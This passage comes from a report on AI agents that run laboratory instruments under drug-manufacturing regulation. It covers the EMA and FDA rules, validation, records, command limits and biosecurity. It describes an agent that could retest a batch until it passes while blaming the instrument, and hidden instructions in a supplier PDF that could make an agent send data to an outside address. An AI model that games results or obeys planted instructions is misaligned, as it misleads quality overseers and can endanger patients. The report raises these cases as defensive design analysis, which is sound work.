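The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so it would exclude many of the experiments Nvidia wants agents to run. The draft would matter if an agent ran a toxicity test and a drug company later submitted the results to the FDA.

The FDA's own plans are uncertain. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency has lost its commissioner, Marty Makary, who strongly supported AI, and its chief AI officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had listed as a contact for the draft, said it was "unclear" who now leads the agency's work on AI. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. (Newer FDA documents may be hard to find by searching for "AI". Because of an executive order, the agency now writes "super intelligence"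 instead, as FDA (2026) explains.)

The ten principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which the EMA developed with the FDA, are much more general. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and adherence to GxP, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*. A laboratory could accept all of these principles and still not know whether its agent may test a batch of tablets. In *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter attributes the slow adoption of AI in drug manufacturing partly to the lack of rules specific to AI.

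### Annex 22 and language models

The EU's draft *Annex 22* is the most specific document and the least favourable to agents. The European Commission prepared it with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. It covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, a company could use only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications".

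An image classifier that checks vials for cracks could qualify. It would have to perform at least as well as the inspection it replaced when tested on images its developers had never seen. The company would then monitor it in use and consider retesting it after any change, even to the lighting. A language model could still do less critical work, such as drafting a training schedule, if a qualified person took responsibility for the output.

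The draft's implications are less clear for an agent that only starts measurements while validated software calculates the results. If the agent can choose which samples to measure again, it can still influence which result the laboratory reports. A cautious inspector would probably consider this critical.

The exclusion of language models may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing reports that many respondents wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency held a workshop on the question from 30 June to 1 July 2026. It asked experts whether guardrails can reliably catch fabricated data, what should happen when they fail, and whether there are decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

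The EMA had hoped to finish the annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting give early 2027 as the completion date. Until then, a drug company buying equipment can't be sure whether language models will remain excluded. The outcome could also influence American rules, because two FDA employees are in the drafting group, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers.

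### Why a changing model is hard to validate

Validation usually means testing a system and then keeping it the same. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent *n* tasks and it makes no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

*n* = 3 ÷ *p*.

The laboratory needs about 300 tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for the same confidence that it is below 0.1%. At ten minutes per test on a real instrument, 3,000 tests would take 500 hours, or about three weeks nonstop.

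The test results apply only to the model and instructions that the laboratory tested. If a cloud provider replaces the model a month later, the new one may be better on average but worse at this task. The laboratory could repeat 300 of the tests, but then it could no longer claim an error rate below 0.1%.

Even if nobody changes a language model, it can respond to the same request with different commands, because it normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens having a better chance. Developers can make it always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences can still change the answer, for example when a computer processes several requests together. One DGX Spark serving four instruments might therefore send a different command to one of them just because the other three were busy.

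Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out problems that would remain even if the EU dropped that exclusion. A laboratory can't prove that its test questions are new to a language model, because it doesn't know what was in the training data. The model also explains its decisions after the fact, and its confidence scores don't reliably indicate whether it is right.

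*Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, makes the good counterargument that validation teams already deal with variable processes, such as visual inspection. No human inspector finds exactly the same cracked vials every day, so factories measure how many known defects trained inspectors catch, and they could measure an agent the same way. But a factory, which would know if it had a new inspector, may not know when a provider has updated a model.

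The most practical solution is probably to validate the simpler program that checks the agent's commands, and to use a local model that changes only after retesting.

### The record of one measurement

Suppose a drug maker's quality laboratory asks an agent to measure the purity of a batch of tablets by liquid chromatography. The batch passes if the purity is at least 98.0%. None of the documents above contains a template for such a record, but together they imply something like this:

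| Part of the record | Example | Why the laboratory needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Analyst's signature at 09:12, for two injections of one batch | To show that the agent stayed within its task |
| Model | Exact model file, numerical precision, software version | To test the same model again |
| Instructions | Goal, standing instructions, permitted commands | One changed sentence can change the agent's behaviour |
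| Inputs | Method document and earlier results that the agent read | To find out whether it used an outdated method |
| Instrument | Column, flow rate, wavelength, last calibration | To repeat the measurement |
| Commands | Every command with its time, including rejected ones | To reconstruct the run |
| Raw data | Original detector file and its checksum, a code that reveals later changes to the file | To recalculate the purity |
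| Changes | Flow rate reduced at 10:41, old and new values, stated reason, approver | To judge whether the change affected the result |
| Review | 98.3%, reviewer's signature | To make a person responsible for the result |

The record also has to include failed and abandoned runs. If the true purity is slightly too low, random error might still produce a passing result 10% of the time. An agent with the instruction to "get a valid result" could blame each failure on the instrument and try again. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be

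1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

If the laboratory kept only the last run, the record would not show any earlier failures. Human analysts have also repeated tests until a batch passed, and inspectors look for signs of this. Limiting the agent to two injections, as in the table, is a simple way to stop it from doing the same.

Automation can make records much better. Software can save each setting as it takes effect, whereas a technician may fill in the notebook from memory at the end of the day. A handwritten record rarely shows that someone skipped a well.

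Someone has to read the records of the agent's commands. A laboratory with 50 runs a day and 100 commands per run would produce 5,000 entries a day. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need about seven hours to read them all, so the laboratory would need another program to find unusual entries, and it would have to validate that program too.

### Command limits, approvals and emergency stops

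The program that checks an agent's commands needs to keep track of what has already happened, because fixed limits on single commands don't prevent every accident. If a well holds 360 microlitres and the limit per command is 100, the agent can overflow the well with four permitted commands. Similarly, bleach and acid may each be on the list of approved liquids, but they release chlorine gas when mixed.

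It makes more sense to require human approval for steps where a mistake would be serious, such as using up a patient's sample or heating a flammable solvent, than for every command. If each of 100 commands takes a minute to check, the checking may take longer than the experiment, and the reviewer will soon start clicking "approve" without reading.

Some errors don't show up in any single approval. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of quality problems at a drug company. Staff approved each rating because it seemed reasonable. A review of several months' results then showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, where the words the tool associated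 with danger didn't come up. Laboratories should therefore also review an agent's decisions in bulk, broken down by instrument, site and type of sample.

An emergency stop should work even if the agent, its computer and the network have all failed. This usually requires a physical button connected directly to the equipment. Engineers have to decide what a safe stop is for each machine. A robot arm should stop moving immediately, but the fan in a cabinet with infectious samples must keep running, and a hot reaction may need cooling. Only a person should be able to restart the equipment.

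The laboratory should also keep its instruments on a separate network and let only approved commands through. Many instruments depend on old versions of Windows that are hard to update, which makes them easy targets. An agent adds another risk because it reads documents. Someone could hide instructions in a supplier's PDF to change a setting or send data to an outside address, and the agent might follow them. Network separation limits the damage but makes cloud models harder to use.

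Automation can make laboratory work safer. A robot can weigh a toxic powder or handle infected cells while the technician stays outside the room, and it spares people thousands of repetitive hand movements. But a robot can also repeat a mistake all night, and nobody will be there to smell a solvent leak.

### Tecan's OpenShell product

Tecan, the Swiss maker of pipetting robots, has released the most relevant example so far. On 2 December 2026, the company announced that AI agents can plan, simulate and run protocols on its equipment. OpenShell, Nvidia's open software for running agents under restrictions, provides the security. The agent works in a closed-off environment and can connect only to approved destinations. OpenShell also manages the agent's credentials and logs every access request, whether allowed or blocked.

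If the agent followed hidden instructions in a PDF to upload results to an unknown address, OpenShell should block the connection and log the attempt. But none of these measures would stop the agent from taking liquid from the wrong tube with a robot it was allowed to control. The simulation might show that a well would overflow or that two parts would collide, but not that someone had mislabeled a tube.

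The log would be a useful part of a GxP record, but the laboratory would still have to add the sample, the settings, the raw data and the signatures. Hal Wehrenberg, a vice president at Tecan, says laboratory managers "remain actively involved", but the announcement doesn't specify which steps they approve. It also doesn't name a customer or give any test results. A buyer could ask Tecan whether outside experts have tried to make an agent bypass its restrictions, and what happened.

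Thermo Fisher could presumably use OpenShell too, but its own statements are much vaguer. On the *AI* page of its corporate website, the company promises to help customers "stay compliant" and keep their data secure. The page doesn't explain how Thermo Fisher would validate an agent, when a person would have to approve a command, or how the company would prevent misuse.

Nvidia has been more specific, with OpenShell and its advice to DGX Spark users about agents' permissions. But Nvidia can't know the safe pressure for a particular chromatography column. Thermo Fisher has to set such limits for its own instruments, and regulated customers will want to see the tests used to set them.

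### Biological misuse

Even if all these checks work, a user could deliberately have the laboratory make something dangerous. Biology causes the most concern. Making a harmful virus or toxin takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and people usually acquire that skill over years of laboratory work. Robots that run proven protocols could replace some of that skill. A remotely operated laboratory could also let customers order experiments without meeting the staff.

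The main existing safeguard is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Many of them compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but much of this screening is voluntary. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening programs missed many versions of toxins and other dangerous proteins that had been redesigned with AI on a computer. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The EU's proposed Biotech Act has an article on biosecurity, but Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law in June, according to the EMA minutes.

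Methods for screening whole experiments are less developed. Ginkgo's software rejected GPT-5's designs if the robots couldn't carry them out, but judging whether a design could help someone cause harm is much harder. Growing a virus, for example, may be part of developing a vaccine. A customer could also divide a project among several laboratories so that each part looked harmless.

Experts disagree about how much AI and robots add to the danger. Sceptics argue that biology depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, and that experiments fail for reasons no protocol mentions. Some evidence supports them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 beginners, those who could use language models were not significantly more likely to complete a set of virus-related laboratory tasks than those who had only the internet.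 But the models are now more than a year out of date and the participants did the work by hand, so the trial doesn't show what a beginner could do with current models and a robot.

Remote laboratories might even reduce the risk if there are few of them and they know their customers. They can log every step, which would give a person planning an attack good reason to avoid them. Instruments that a customer owns are harder to monitor. A drug company may buy a DGX Spark to keep its data in the building, but then no outsider can see what the agent is making. If the user ran an open model and removed its safeguards, the check on the DNA order might be the only one left.
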